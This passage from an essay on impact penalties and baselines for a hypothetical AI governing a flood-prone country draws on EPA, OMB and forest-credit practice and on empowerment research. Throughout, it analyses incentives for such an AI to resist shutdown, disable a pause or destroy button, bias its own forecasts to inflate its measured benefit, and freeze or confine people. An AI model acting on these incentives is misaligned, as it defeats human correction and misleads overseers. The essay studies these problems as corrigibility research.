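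The starting-state baseline does best here. On the first day, people could run their services and the districts were dry, so training people lowers the AI's penalty by 2.5, provided the penalty covers the years after the AI leaves. This baseline gives the AI a reason to prepare for its departure when the measure counts people's options, but it may lead the AI to resist being switched off when the measure counts the AI's abilities.

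If the AI hasn't trained anyone, the same baseline gives it a reason to stay, because leaving would now flood four districts for five years, a loss of 2.0. It could also truthfully tell voters in year 15 that the lowlands will flood if it leaves. They might be right to keep it on for a while, even though it caused the problem. A reward for training people, starting well before the vote, would make this less likely, but the AI shouldn't decide whether the trainees are ready.

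### Who may press the switch

Krakovna raised another difficulty in the comments on the 2018 post. The switch in the grid could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should obey, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The grid doesn't distinguish the two, so an agent that always leaves the switch alone is wrong in the second case. Turner made a similar point on AXRP, saying that the stepwise baseline treats people correcting or shutting down an agent no differently from wind blowing through a door.

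Voters, a colonel staging a coup or a failed electrical transformer might each end the AI's rule over a country. If all three would succeed unless the AI acted, absolute counting discourages it from resisting any of them, while decrease-only counting lets it resist all of them. People would want it to yield to the voters, repair the transformer and at least not give the colonel control of the payment system.

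Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate objectives for deferring to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact objective extends AUP. The objectives are ranked so that no amount of task reward can make up for blocking the switch. With this ranking, the AI wouldn't need a large penalty on every gain in power to make it leave office. The designers would still have to specify whose orders count, because after a disputed election two governments might each order the AI to obey them.

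## Regulations and forest credits: how people define the world without a policy

Human governments have for decades estimated the effects of their own policies while running the institutions those policies change. Their practice is the closest precedent available to the designers of a governing AI. Nobody wrote the rules for these estimates with AI in mind, so the comparisons with AI baselines are inferences.

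### A future without the rule

Before a US federal agency issues a major regulation, it has to weigh the costs and benefits, which requires estimating what would happen without the regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines this baseline in its guidelines as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed rule. It warns analysts not to use the world as it was before the rule, because the economy may change even if the agency does nothing.

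Suppose a growing town has 100 cases of a lung disease a year. In ten years it would have 140 a year without a new limit on smoke and 110 with it. The limit looks harmful compared with the starting state, since cases rise by 10, but it prevents 30 cases a year compared with the forecast without the limit.

A forecast leaves more room for judgement than a record of past conditions. The EPA asks analysts to forecast "business as usual" rather than an unusual scenario, and to treat costs and benefits evenly. For example, an analyst who expects rapid progress in pollution control shouldn't ignore likely progress in other industries.

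Analysts also normally assume that everybody obeys the existing rules, even where some people don't. If some factories dump waste illegally and a new rule pays for inspectors who stop them, the analysis will show no benefit from the inspections, because nobody dumps waste in the baseline. EPA allows a second baseline with partial compliance when the difference could matter. The never-activated baseline involves the same choice. Analysts could assume that its human offices follow their manuals perfectly, or that they lose files and miss deadlines as real offices do, which would make the AI look better by comparison.

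People may react to a rule before it takes effect. For such cases, an earlier edition of the guidelines (EPA 2010) let analysts start the comparison sooner, for instance on the day the authorising law was signed. If a country announces two years ahead that an AI will run its coast, people may stop applying for apprenticeships at the coast office. A baseline that starts on the AI's first day would treat the resulting staff shortage as part of the country's original state, although the AI's appointment caused it.

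### Before or after the statute

Legislators often pass a law that orders an agency to write a rule and settles much of the rule's content. The analyst must then decide whether the baseline includes the law. A pre-statute baseline excludes both the law and the rule, while a post-statute baseline includes the law, which may take effect without the rule, and excludes only the rule.

In a hypothetical case, a chemical in drinking water makes 100 people ill each year. A new law sets a limit that water companies must meet whether or not the agency does anything. The law alone would cut the number to 30. The agency's rule repeats the limit and adds monthly testing, which cuts the number to 20. Meeting the limit costs $40 million a year, testing costs $12 million, and preventing one illness is worth $1 million.

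| | Pre-statute baseline | Post-statute baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses a year in the baseline | 100 | 30 |
| Illnesses a year with the rule | 20 | 20 |
| Benefit | $80 million | $10 million |
| Cost | $52 million | $12 million |
| Net benefit | $28 million | −$2 million |

With the pre-statute baseline, the agency's rule looks excellent because it gets credit for the law's effects. The post-statute baseline shows that monthly testing, the only part the agency chose for itself, costs slightly more than it is worth.

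The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) addresses this choice in Circular A-4, its guidance on regulatory analysis. Under the 2003 version, agencies should use a pre-statute baseline when much of a rule repeats requirements that may take effect anyway, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). If they can separate the parts where they have discretion, they may judge those parts against a post-statute baseline. OMB revised the circular in November 2023 and made it more favourable to post-statute baselines. The draft revision contained the first changes OMB had proposed in twenty years (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*).

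OMB rescinded the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 after fifteen months, on 12 February 2025, and reinstated the earlier text. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to late June 2026. OMB's director also rescinded the revision of a companion circular on discount rates and reinstated the 1992 version, effective immediately (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). EPA still presents its 2024 guidelines as current, although they cite the rescinded version of Circular A-4.

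The pre-statute baseline works like the inaction baseline, with the government idle since before the law. The post-statute baseline works like the stepwise one and leaves out only the latest step. In the example, the law has a net benefit of $30 million and the testing has a net benefit of −$2 million, so the two steps add up to the same $28 million. But if nobody analyses the law itself, post-statute comparisons leave out most of the effect on people.

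US agencies use something close to a stepwise baseline for interim rules, which take effect while the agency prepares a final version. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) explains how agencies should apply an order to repeal at least ten regulations for each new one. For a final rule, agencies count only the change in costs from the interim rule it replaces. They normally have to offset the interim rule as well, so its full cost is counted once. But a final rule that adds only a trivial cost may be exempt. A similar small allowance let the lowland country's farmland shrink by 3% a year without a penalty.

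### No action, and no new law

Federal agencies in the US must also describe the environmental effects of major projects and compare them with alternatives. One alternative is "no action", and its meaning depends on the proposal. For a new dam, it means not building the dam, but for a new plan for a forest that an agency already manages, it means keeping the current plan. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality drew this distinction in its 1981 guidance. The council withdrew its regulations on environmental review in 2025, but the statute still requires a reasonable range of alternatives, as the Interior Department notes in the Federal Register (2026).

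According to ELR's *Standing Trees, Inc. v. United States Forest Service* (2025), an environmental group complained that the Forest Service had authorised logging projects in the White Mountain National Forest without analysing alternatives, including no action. The court denied the group summary judgment and pointed to the agency's analysis of the forest's present and expected condition without the projects.

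Without the projects, Forest Service staff would still fight fires and repair roads, whereas an AI that ran the forest and took the plain no-op would stop doing both. Defining "no action" as continuing present management therefore avoids the problem of the flooded lowlands. It is also a working example of the standing rules considered earlier as a replacement for the no-op.

As with the stepwise baseline, each comparison also starts from whatever the agency is doing at the time. If the present plan allows logging on 1,000 hectares a year and the new one would allow 1,100, the comparison covers only the extra 100. Only an earlier review, if there was one, would have considered whether logging the first 1,000 was a good idea.

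Budget officials also treat new legislative proposals as changes from a baseline. For programmes that continue without a yearly vote, such as pensions, OMB's *Development of Baseline Estimates* (2023) generally bases the projection on current law. For spending that needs a yearly vote, OMB carries the current year's level forward. Heniff (2003), in *Baselines and Scorekeeping in the Federal Budget Process*, describes the baselines of both OMB and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) as projections of what would happen if existing budget policies stayed the same.

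The CBO baseline differs from EPA's in that it assumes the law won't change, even if everyone expects it to change next month. A report in Tax Notes stresses that the baseline is not a "best guess" about future policy. It leaves out even bills that both chambers of Congress have passed but that aren't yet law. The advantage is that officials have less to decide, and so fewer chances to decide in their own favour.

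Legislators can still take advantage of such a baseline when they write the law. Suppose a tax cut loses the government $10 billion a year and is written to expire after five years. Its official ten-year cost is $50 billion. If legislators later extend it for another five years, the extension adds $50 billion, because the tax would have gone back up under current law, and the official total is correctly $100 billion. But if officials switch at that point to a baseline in which present tax rates continue, the extension officially costs nothing, and the total stays at $50 billion. EPA warns its analysts not to combine results from different baselines.

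A governing AI could get the same advantage from its own orders. In the lowland country, it might divert the river under a five-year order, making the farmland unusable for that time. Look-ahead subtracts 0.5 for the lost farmland. If the AI then renews the order for fifteen years and the designers treat the renewal as present management, another 1.5 of lost farmland carries no penalty. The plain stepwise baseline would count this loss if the river would otherwise return to its bed when the order expired, because renewing the order would then be a new action.

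### Payment for trees still standing

With forest carbon credits, the people who forecast the baseline also earn money from the result. In the projects known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a developer protects a forest and forecasts how much of it would have disappeared without the project. The developer can then sell credits for the difference between the forecast loss and the actual loss, and companies buy them to offset their own emissions.

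Let $F$ be the forecast loss of forest without the project, $A$ the loss that actually occurs, and $C$ the loss that would really have occurred without the project. Then

$$\text{credited} = F - A, \qquad \text{saved} = C - A, \qquad \text{excess} = F - C$$

If the forecast loss $F$ is 200 hectares, the actual loss $A$ is 100 and the loss without the project $C$ would have been 110, the developer sells credits for 100 hectares after saving 10. A developer can earn more by reducing $A$, which means paying guards and finding other work for people who clear land, or by raising $F$, which only requires forecasting more loss. Nobody observes $C$, so the buyer can't easily tell which the developer has done.

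In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (*Science*, 2023), West, Wunder and colleagues used synthetic controls to test these forecasts for 26 projects in six countries on three continents. For each project, this method combines several real places into a comparison area, weighted so that together they resemble the project area before the project began. What happens in the comparison area afterwards is the estimate of $C$. Economists used much the same method to model a Britain that had stayed in the EU.

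Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. West and colleagues attribute the gap to the developers' forecasts, which differed from what later happened in the comparison areas. Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) adds that the study focused on 18 projects because only those had published enough information about their baselines, which left a third of the sample hard for outsiders to check.

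Verra, which runs a large registry of such credits, replied on its website the next day. Its *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) called the conclusions "patently unreliable" and objected, among other things, to the size of the sample. The registry held 93 projects, with 124 more in preparation, and West and colleagues had dropped two of their 26, leaving 24. The sample size is a fair reason not to apply the result to every project, but 24 out of 93 is about a quarter, which is a respectable sample unless the chosen projects were unusually bad.

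A later test makes that less likely. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries. As its title indicates, it found some real gains, a somewhat more favourable result than the earlier test's, but also continued excess credits. Both tests used synthetic controls, so both would be wrong in the same direction if projects tended to protect forests that were in more danger than the comparison areas. The method can also make a project look better than it is, if loggers leave the protected forest and cut trees in the comparison area instead.

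The developers could have forecast too much deforestation without being dishonest. In the Brazilian Amazon, deforestation fell across the region during the early years of several projects, which made even honest forecasts too high. A market could also fill with excessive forecasts because developers who forecast too much deforestation have plenty of credits to sell and stay in business, while those who forecast too little may have none. The same could happen with governing AIs if countries compared several systems and chose the one with the largest forecast benefit.

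Under a method Verra published in November 2023, developers no longer forecast deforestation themselves. Verra obtains an estimate for a whole region and gives each project a share based on the mapped risk of deforestation. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though Verra earns a fee on the credits it issues.

### When the forecaster also governs

West and colleagues could check the forecasts because the developer of a forest project doesn't control the satellites that photograph the forest, and because there are other forests to compare it with. A governing AI might hold all the country's statistics and leave no part of the country outside its rule to compare with the rest.

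Suppose the AI in the lowland country forecasts that from year 11 the engineers would have faced a 10% yearly risk of losing the four lowland districts, instead of the 2% in the never-activated baseline. The engineers had run the pumps for the previous ten years without such a flood, but this does not rule out the higher figure, because a 10% yearly risk would still leave about a 35% chance of ten years without a flood. The AI could also point out, truthfully, that the pumps were newer then.

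The table shows the results in year 20, when the country the AI governs has eight options. The penalties cover only the four lowland districts.

| Forecast yearly risk of a flood without the AI | Benefit of having the AI | Penalty if the AI has let the districts flood (decrease-only) | Penalty if the AI has kept them dry (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 options | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 0.7 options | 0.33 | 0.07 |
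| 10% | 2.6 options | 0.14 | 0.26 |

The gloomy forecast makes the measured benefit of the AI's rule almost four times as large as it was with the 2% figure. Under decrease-only counting, it also cuts the penalty for ruining the districts by more than half, because on that forecast they would probably have flooded anyway.

Under absolute counting, however, an AI that keeps the districts dry can reduce its penalty by forecasting that they would have stayed dry anyway. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the designers use the measurement. If the AI's mandate depended on its measured benefit while its reward carried an absolute penalty, the designers could require it to use a single published forecast for both. The AI would then have opposing incentives to bias the forecast, though there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

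An analyst with a stake in the result can also use a sound baseline but report only part of the difference. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) accuses EPA of this. When the agency proposed looser controls on plants that emit ethylene oxide, a known carcinogen, it estimated what the industry would save but put no number on the health benefits people would lose. Under EPA's own guidelines, analysts should put equal effort into estimating costs and benefits. Similarly, the AI in the lowland country could put a figure on the benefit of saving the harbour town and mention only in a footnote, without a figure, that nobody can run the public services any more.

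### Outside forecasters

One remedy is to have somebody else make the forecast. *Basing Budget Baselines*, a law article, proposes using the expectations of nonpartisan experts for budgets, either at the Congressional Budget Office or at independent think tanks, on the ground that some predictions have smaller errors and less bias than others.

But it is hard to tell who is good at predicting what would have happened without a policy. A budget office can check its forecast of next year's tax revenue once the year is over, but nobody can observe how many floods the lowland country would have had without its AI. EPA has done relatively few studies of its past regulations, and it lists forming a reasonable counterfactual among the difficulties. A forecaster could build a record by predicting things that do happen, such as next year's water levels, but accuracy there would be weak evidence of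 accuracy about a country without the AI.

The outside body also needs its own information. Even honest staff may reproduce the AI's forecast if they use its figures for rainfall, repairs and the condition of the pumps. For the pumps, a few dozen gauges that the AI can't alter might be enough. For courts or schools, the body would have to collect so much information that it would start to resemble a second government, and it would need a budget that the AI couldn't control.

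If experts disagree about what would happen without a policy, they can publish several baselines. EPA did so in 2019 when it analysed the repeal of a rule defining which waters federal law protects, because nobody knew how many states would keep protecting the same waters on their own. A minister can work with a range of estimates, but an impact penalty has to be a single number. The designers could apply whichever forecast gives the larger penalty. With the forecasts in the table, this would discourage the AI from letting the districts flood, but under absolute counting it would also discourage the AI from keeping them dry.

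### Places the AI doesn't run

A country could instead keep some districts outside the AI's rule as a comparison group. *Baselines for Greenhouse Gas Reductions*, an older paper, explains that comparison groups may work for a project made up of small activities, if there are enough similar cases outside it. For a large project with no obvious equivalent, the analyst has to work out what its sponsor would have done otherwise.

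The pumps are closer to the large project. Suppose the engineers keep one of the four pumping stations for ten years, and the yearly risk of a flood there is either 1% or 4%. The chance of ten years without a flood is then 90% or 66%, so no flood is the most likely result either way, and it tells people little about which risk is right. With forty such stations, people could expect about 4 floods or about 16 over the same period, which would make the two risks much easier to tell apart. But the country doesn't have forty, and a single storm could flood many stations at once.

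The comparison district would also differ from a country without an AI, because the AI controls the rivers that run into it and its residents may move to safer places or adopt the AI's methods. If the AI's mandate depends on the comparison, it gains when the district's engineers fail, and it may also be in charge of ordering their spare parts. Residents might object to accepting a higher risk so that others could have better statistics. Still, the arrangement would keep some engineers in practice, which could be more valuable than the data.

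Comparison groups suit routine decisions better. If the AI handles 100,000 benefit claims a year, a lottery could send 2,000 of them to human officials, and auditors could compare errors, delays and appeals. This would measure how well the AI handles claims, but not what the whole benefits system would look like if people had been designing it for the last twenty years.

### Baselines written in advance

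People could also write the forecast before the AI takes charge, while it has no control over the records, so that it can't make the forecast gloomier later. But the forest developers also made their forecasts in advance, and deforestation in the comparison areas didn't match them. Sven Wunder, one of West's co-authors, called for both better baselines and regular assessment of what projects achieve, in EFI's *Study finds carbon offset projects are overstating climate impacts*. Each reassessment, however, gives a governing AI another chance to influence the result.

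A partial answer is to fix a formula instead of a number. In year 0 the engineers might write that the yearly risk of a flood from year 11 on would be 2% in a normal year and 6% in a very wet one. If three of the ten years turn out very wet, the expected number of options in the country without the AI is

$$4 + 4 \times 0.98^{7} \times 0.94^{3} \approx 6.9$$

The benefit of having the AI then rises from 0.7 options to 1.1 because of the weather, not because of the AI's opinion of the engineers. A neighbouring country's weather service could supply the rainfall figures.

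The formula includes only the causes that the engineers thought of. If somebody abroad invents a much more reliable pump in year 8, a human government would probably have bought it, and the true risk without the AI would have fallen. Somebody would have to add a term for that to the formula, and by year 20 perhaps only the AI will still understand both the formula and the pumps.

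## Counting people's options directly, without a baseline

A designer could drop the baseline and reward the AI for how much people can achieve from where they are now. The AI would then not have to forecast how the country would have fared if it had not acted, which nobody can observe. It would still have to predict what happens next, but people can check those predictions.

### Whose abilities the penalty measures

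Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the AI could do, so harm to people counts only if it also removes one of the AI's options. This often happens when a robot and a person share a room, because a broken vase, for example, is lost to both.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner acknowledged that some damage is too far from the agent to count as a loss of its own options. He gave the example of vases broken on the other side of the planet, which AUP might be expected to penalise: "They'll never show up in optimal value calculations." With a governing AI, even nearby damage might not reduce the AI's own options. If a village loses its footpath to the sea, an AI that runs pumps and payments can still do everything it could do before.

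Turner nevertheless thought that a minimal design needn't account for other agents' power, as long as the AI doesn't gain much power for itself. That is a reasonable hope for an AI that starts with little power, but a governing AI has power from the first day and can take options away from people without gaining more.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other agents' expected rewards to the AI's own. In one of its grid worlds, two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has a single key. If the first agent ignores the second's reward, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. If the first agent gives the second's reward a weight of just 0.012, it returns the key on its way out and scores −25, while the second scores −33.

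In another example, several agents want a doll near their own entrances. An agent that values the average outcome moves the doll closer to most of them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried an agent that counts only losses from the starting state, and it leaves the doll alone because moving it would harm one of the others. So a designer who wants the AI to avoid harming anyone, rather than to do good on balance, is back to using a starting-state baseline.

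### The bystander in the corner

If the AI counts people's options, the designer has to decide whose options to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examines assistants that serve one person, the user, while a bystander is present. The assistants were trained in 400 five-by-five grids, each containing both people and boxes that can block either of them. The assistant can move boxes, and in one condition it can also freeze the bystander for three steps.

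The paper measures empowerment, which is how much a person's actions affect the state of the world a few steps later. An assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of grids in which this happened:

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal and helps with it |
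|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any drop counts, however small, so rates near half are weak evidence by themselves. The 96% rate is much harder to attribute to chance. The paper's explanation is that the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes it. The assistant that maximises empowerment already assumes the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze anyone.

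Some of the harm came from neglect. In one grid, the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because the user's goal never appears in that corner. A governing AI that served only the people on its list could neglect everyone else in the same way, without doing anything to them.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 further grids where an assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell, and according to the paper there is no ground truth about how to weight the two people. The measurement also needs its own baseline, an assistant that acts at random. Such an assistant can block a bystander by accident, so doing better than it is a low standard.

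### From one goal to a whole population

Empowerment can also reward influence that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but provides seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The other lets the person reach any of the goals. The useless switches score 9 bits of empowerment and the helpful assistant scores 3.7. (Each bit doubles the number of outcomes a person can choose between, so 9 bits means 512.)

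Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, therefore count the goals that people could attain. A goal is a set of states that someone might want, such as all those in which they live in the harbour town. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal a person actually has. For each person $h$ and each possible goal $g$, it estimates how likely the person would be to attain the goal if they tried:

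$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[C_h^g(s')\bigr] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ depends on the AI's own plans and on a model of how people behave, and $\gamma_h$, a number below 1, makes a goal count for less the longer it takes. The person's power is then

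$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable options. With $\zeta$ at 2, two goals with a 100% chance of success give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

The next formula combines everyone's power:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

A larger $\xi$ gives more weight to the least powerful people. Suppose $\xi$ is 1 and a country has two people, one with eight certain options and one with two. Doubling the first person's options raises $P$ by 0.15, and doubling the second person's raises it by 0.74.

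The long-term total, which the AI tries to increase, is

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Bigr)^{\rho}\Bigr]$$

The present step is $t$, and $u$ runs over the present and all later steps. The AI's own discount factor $\gamma_r$ makes distant steps count for less. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to periods when people have little power, and a larger $\rho$ gives more weight to futures that turn out badly. The AI favours actions that lead to a higher $L$ but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

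Heitzig and Potham prove that the formulas for $I$ and $P$ follow from lists of axioms. The axioms require, for example, that swapping people's names changes nothing and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one counts as an improvement. For $C$, they choose the simplest of a family of formulas that the axioms allow. For the totals over time and across uncertain futures, the axioms allow three types of formula each, and Heitzig and Potham choose the type that discourages inequality and risk.

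They also prove a limit on trading away a person's last real choice. If someone goes from two certain options to one, gains to others cannot outweigh that loss as long as at most $2^{\xi}-1$ people gain and each of them also started with two. When $\xi$ is 1, this covers gains to only one other person. Covering gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

There is less evidence about how the AI would behave. Four results have proofs, but only for toy situations with one person. Heitzig and Potham make their other predictions "without formal analysis", including that the AI would follow social norms and share resources fairly equally. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes one learning experiment, in which a locked door blocks a person's way in a small grid. In all five runs the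 robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. That is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't test what the AI would do when people want conflicting things, as they do in any country.

### Year 20 in bits

Neither paper uses a country as an example, so the figures here are inferences from the formulas. If the lowland country's ten options are treated as ten goals that each person could attain for certain or not at all, a person's power is the logarithm of the number of options available to them.

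| State of the country in year 20 | Options | Power per person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI stops and the lowlands flood | 4 | 2 bits |
| The AI governs | 8 | 3 bits |
| The AI governs, and people can run public services again | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| The AI governs, and people can live in the fishing villages again | 9 | 3.17 bits |

Counting options directly avoids several of the earlier problems. If the AI lets the harbour town drown, each person loses 0.19 bits, so the AI has no reason to undo the town's rescue. Stopping the pumps loses one bit. Returning a diverted river to its bed counts in the AI's favour no matter when the AI does it, and training people to run public services gains 0.17 bits. None of these results depends on what the engineers would have done without the AI.

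In the first two rows, the AI also has a reason to stay in office, since its departure would halve everyone's options. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help for good. In their numerical example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without. The robot then disables the pause button too if it expects the person to press it more than about one time in eleven.

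They suggest making the AI assume that it might break down at any step, so that it avoids making people dependent on it. In the lowland country, this would give the AI a good reason to keep a crew of engineers in practice. But designers would again have to consider the country with an idle AI, this time as a possible future, and specify what happens to the pumps there.

### Keeping the villages open

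The measure gives the fishing villages the same 0.17 bits as the ability to run public services, even though the villagers left by choice, so the AI still gains by preserving something that perhaps nobody wants. Krakovna and colleagues warned that an agent maximising its own empowerment would have an incentive to interfere, and they didn't see how to define an empowerment measure that avoids this. The same problem arises when the measure counts people's options instead of the agent's.

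Counting options directly makes the problem milder. The starting-state baseline rewarded the AI for keeping people in the villages, whereas a count of options rewards it for making sure that people could live there. The AI can do this by repairing the jetty and maintaining a few empty houses, and a villager who leaves loses no options. Forcing that villager to stay would cut their options from ten to one, and their power from 3.32 bits to 0.

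But a village needs more than houses. Without neighbours, a school or anyone to crew a boat, nobody can live the way the villagers did, so the option may exist only while enough people stay. Suppose the country has a million people, subsidies have failed, and the AI can keep the villages alive only by forbidding $k$ residents to leave. Those residents have one option each, and everyone else has ten instead of nine. With $\xi$ at 1, the value in the 2025 paper, the population's total power rises if

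$$k + \frac{1{,}000{,}000 - k}{10} < \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{9}$$

which holds for any $k$ up to 12,345. The formula would let the AI confine a few thousand people so that everyone else could, if they ever wished, take up fishing. With $\xi$ at 6 it couldn't justify confining even one, but a larger population would need a larger $\xi$, and the AI would then pay attention to almost nobody except the least powerful.

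A count also doesn't reflect which options people have. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent's empowerment could stay the same if it replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the destruction of a vase or dish whenever something else took its place. The AI could let one lowland district flood and open a resort elsewhere, and the country would still have eight options.

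Some interference would be mild enough to welcome. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, but asking again lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once and then obeys. A villager selling the last boat could accept being asked to confirm the sale. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to withhold the means of self-harm from anyone it thinks would use them, which gives it much more discretion over what people may do.

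### The people in the model

All of these numbers depend on the AI's model of how people behave. Those in the table are for people who always get the option they want. If people instead make mistakes, and pick the option they want only about 7.4 times as often as any other given option, then with eight options they get it 51% of the time. With $\zeta$ at 2, eight options now give 1.08 bits and nine give 1.05, and the AI would do best by offering six.

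Heitzig and Potham intend this effect, so that the AI doesn't overwhelm people with choices. But it means the AI's opinion of people's competence determines whether restoring a lost skill counts as a gain or a loss. An AI that underestimated its citizens would have a reason to take options away from them.

The model can also contain a hidden baseline. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe people as partly deliberate and partly habitual, with a default way of behaving that reflects social norms, and the data on those habits must come from some period. A model trained on records from year 0 would include people who know how to run public services, so it would give a count of nine options in year 20, when the country has eight. Training on records from year 20 would give the correct count, but people's dependence on the AI might then be modeled as a fixed trait, and the estimate of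 what they could learn would be too low.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their results apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate. Still, a model of what people can do is easier to test than a forecast of a country that never had an AI. For example, auditors could ask fifty people to run a pumping station for a day, under supervision, and count how many manage it.

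The list of goals is harder to test. Suppose its writers had listed the harbour town as ten separate streets. The country would then have seventeen options in year 20, and losing the town would remove 1.28 bits instead of 0.19. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the AI's model as a goal, so nobody has to write a list, but the count then depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention further work on how an AI with such an objective could game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

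A designer could give the AI some other task and use people's power as a limit on it, instead of having the AI maximise that power. Heitzig and Potham mention two such rules, which both reintroduce an explicit baseline. One requires long-term power to stay at or above its level on the first day. The other allows an action only if the expected result is at least as good as keeping today's level of power forever. While the villagers are leaving, either rule could forbid the AI to let them go unless it can offer the country something else of equal value. If an accident cuts the country's options from ten to eight, the rule based on today's level then requires the AI to preserve only eight.
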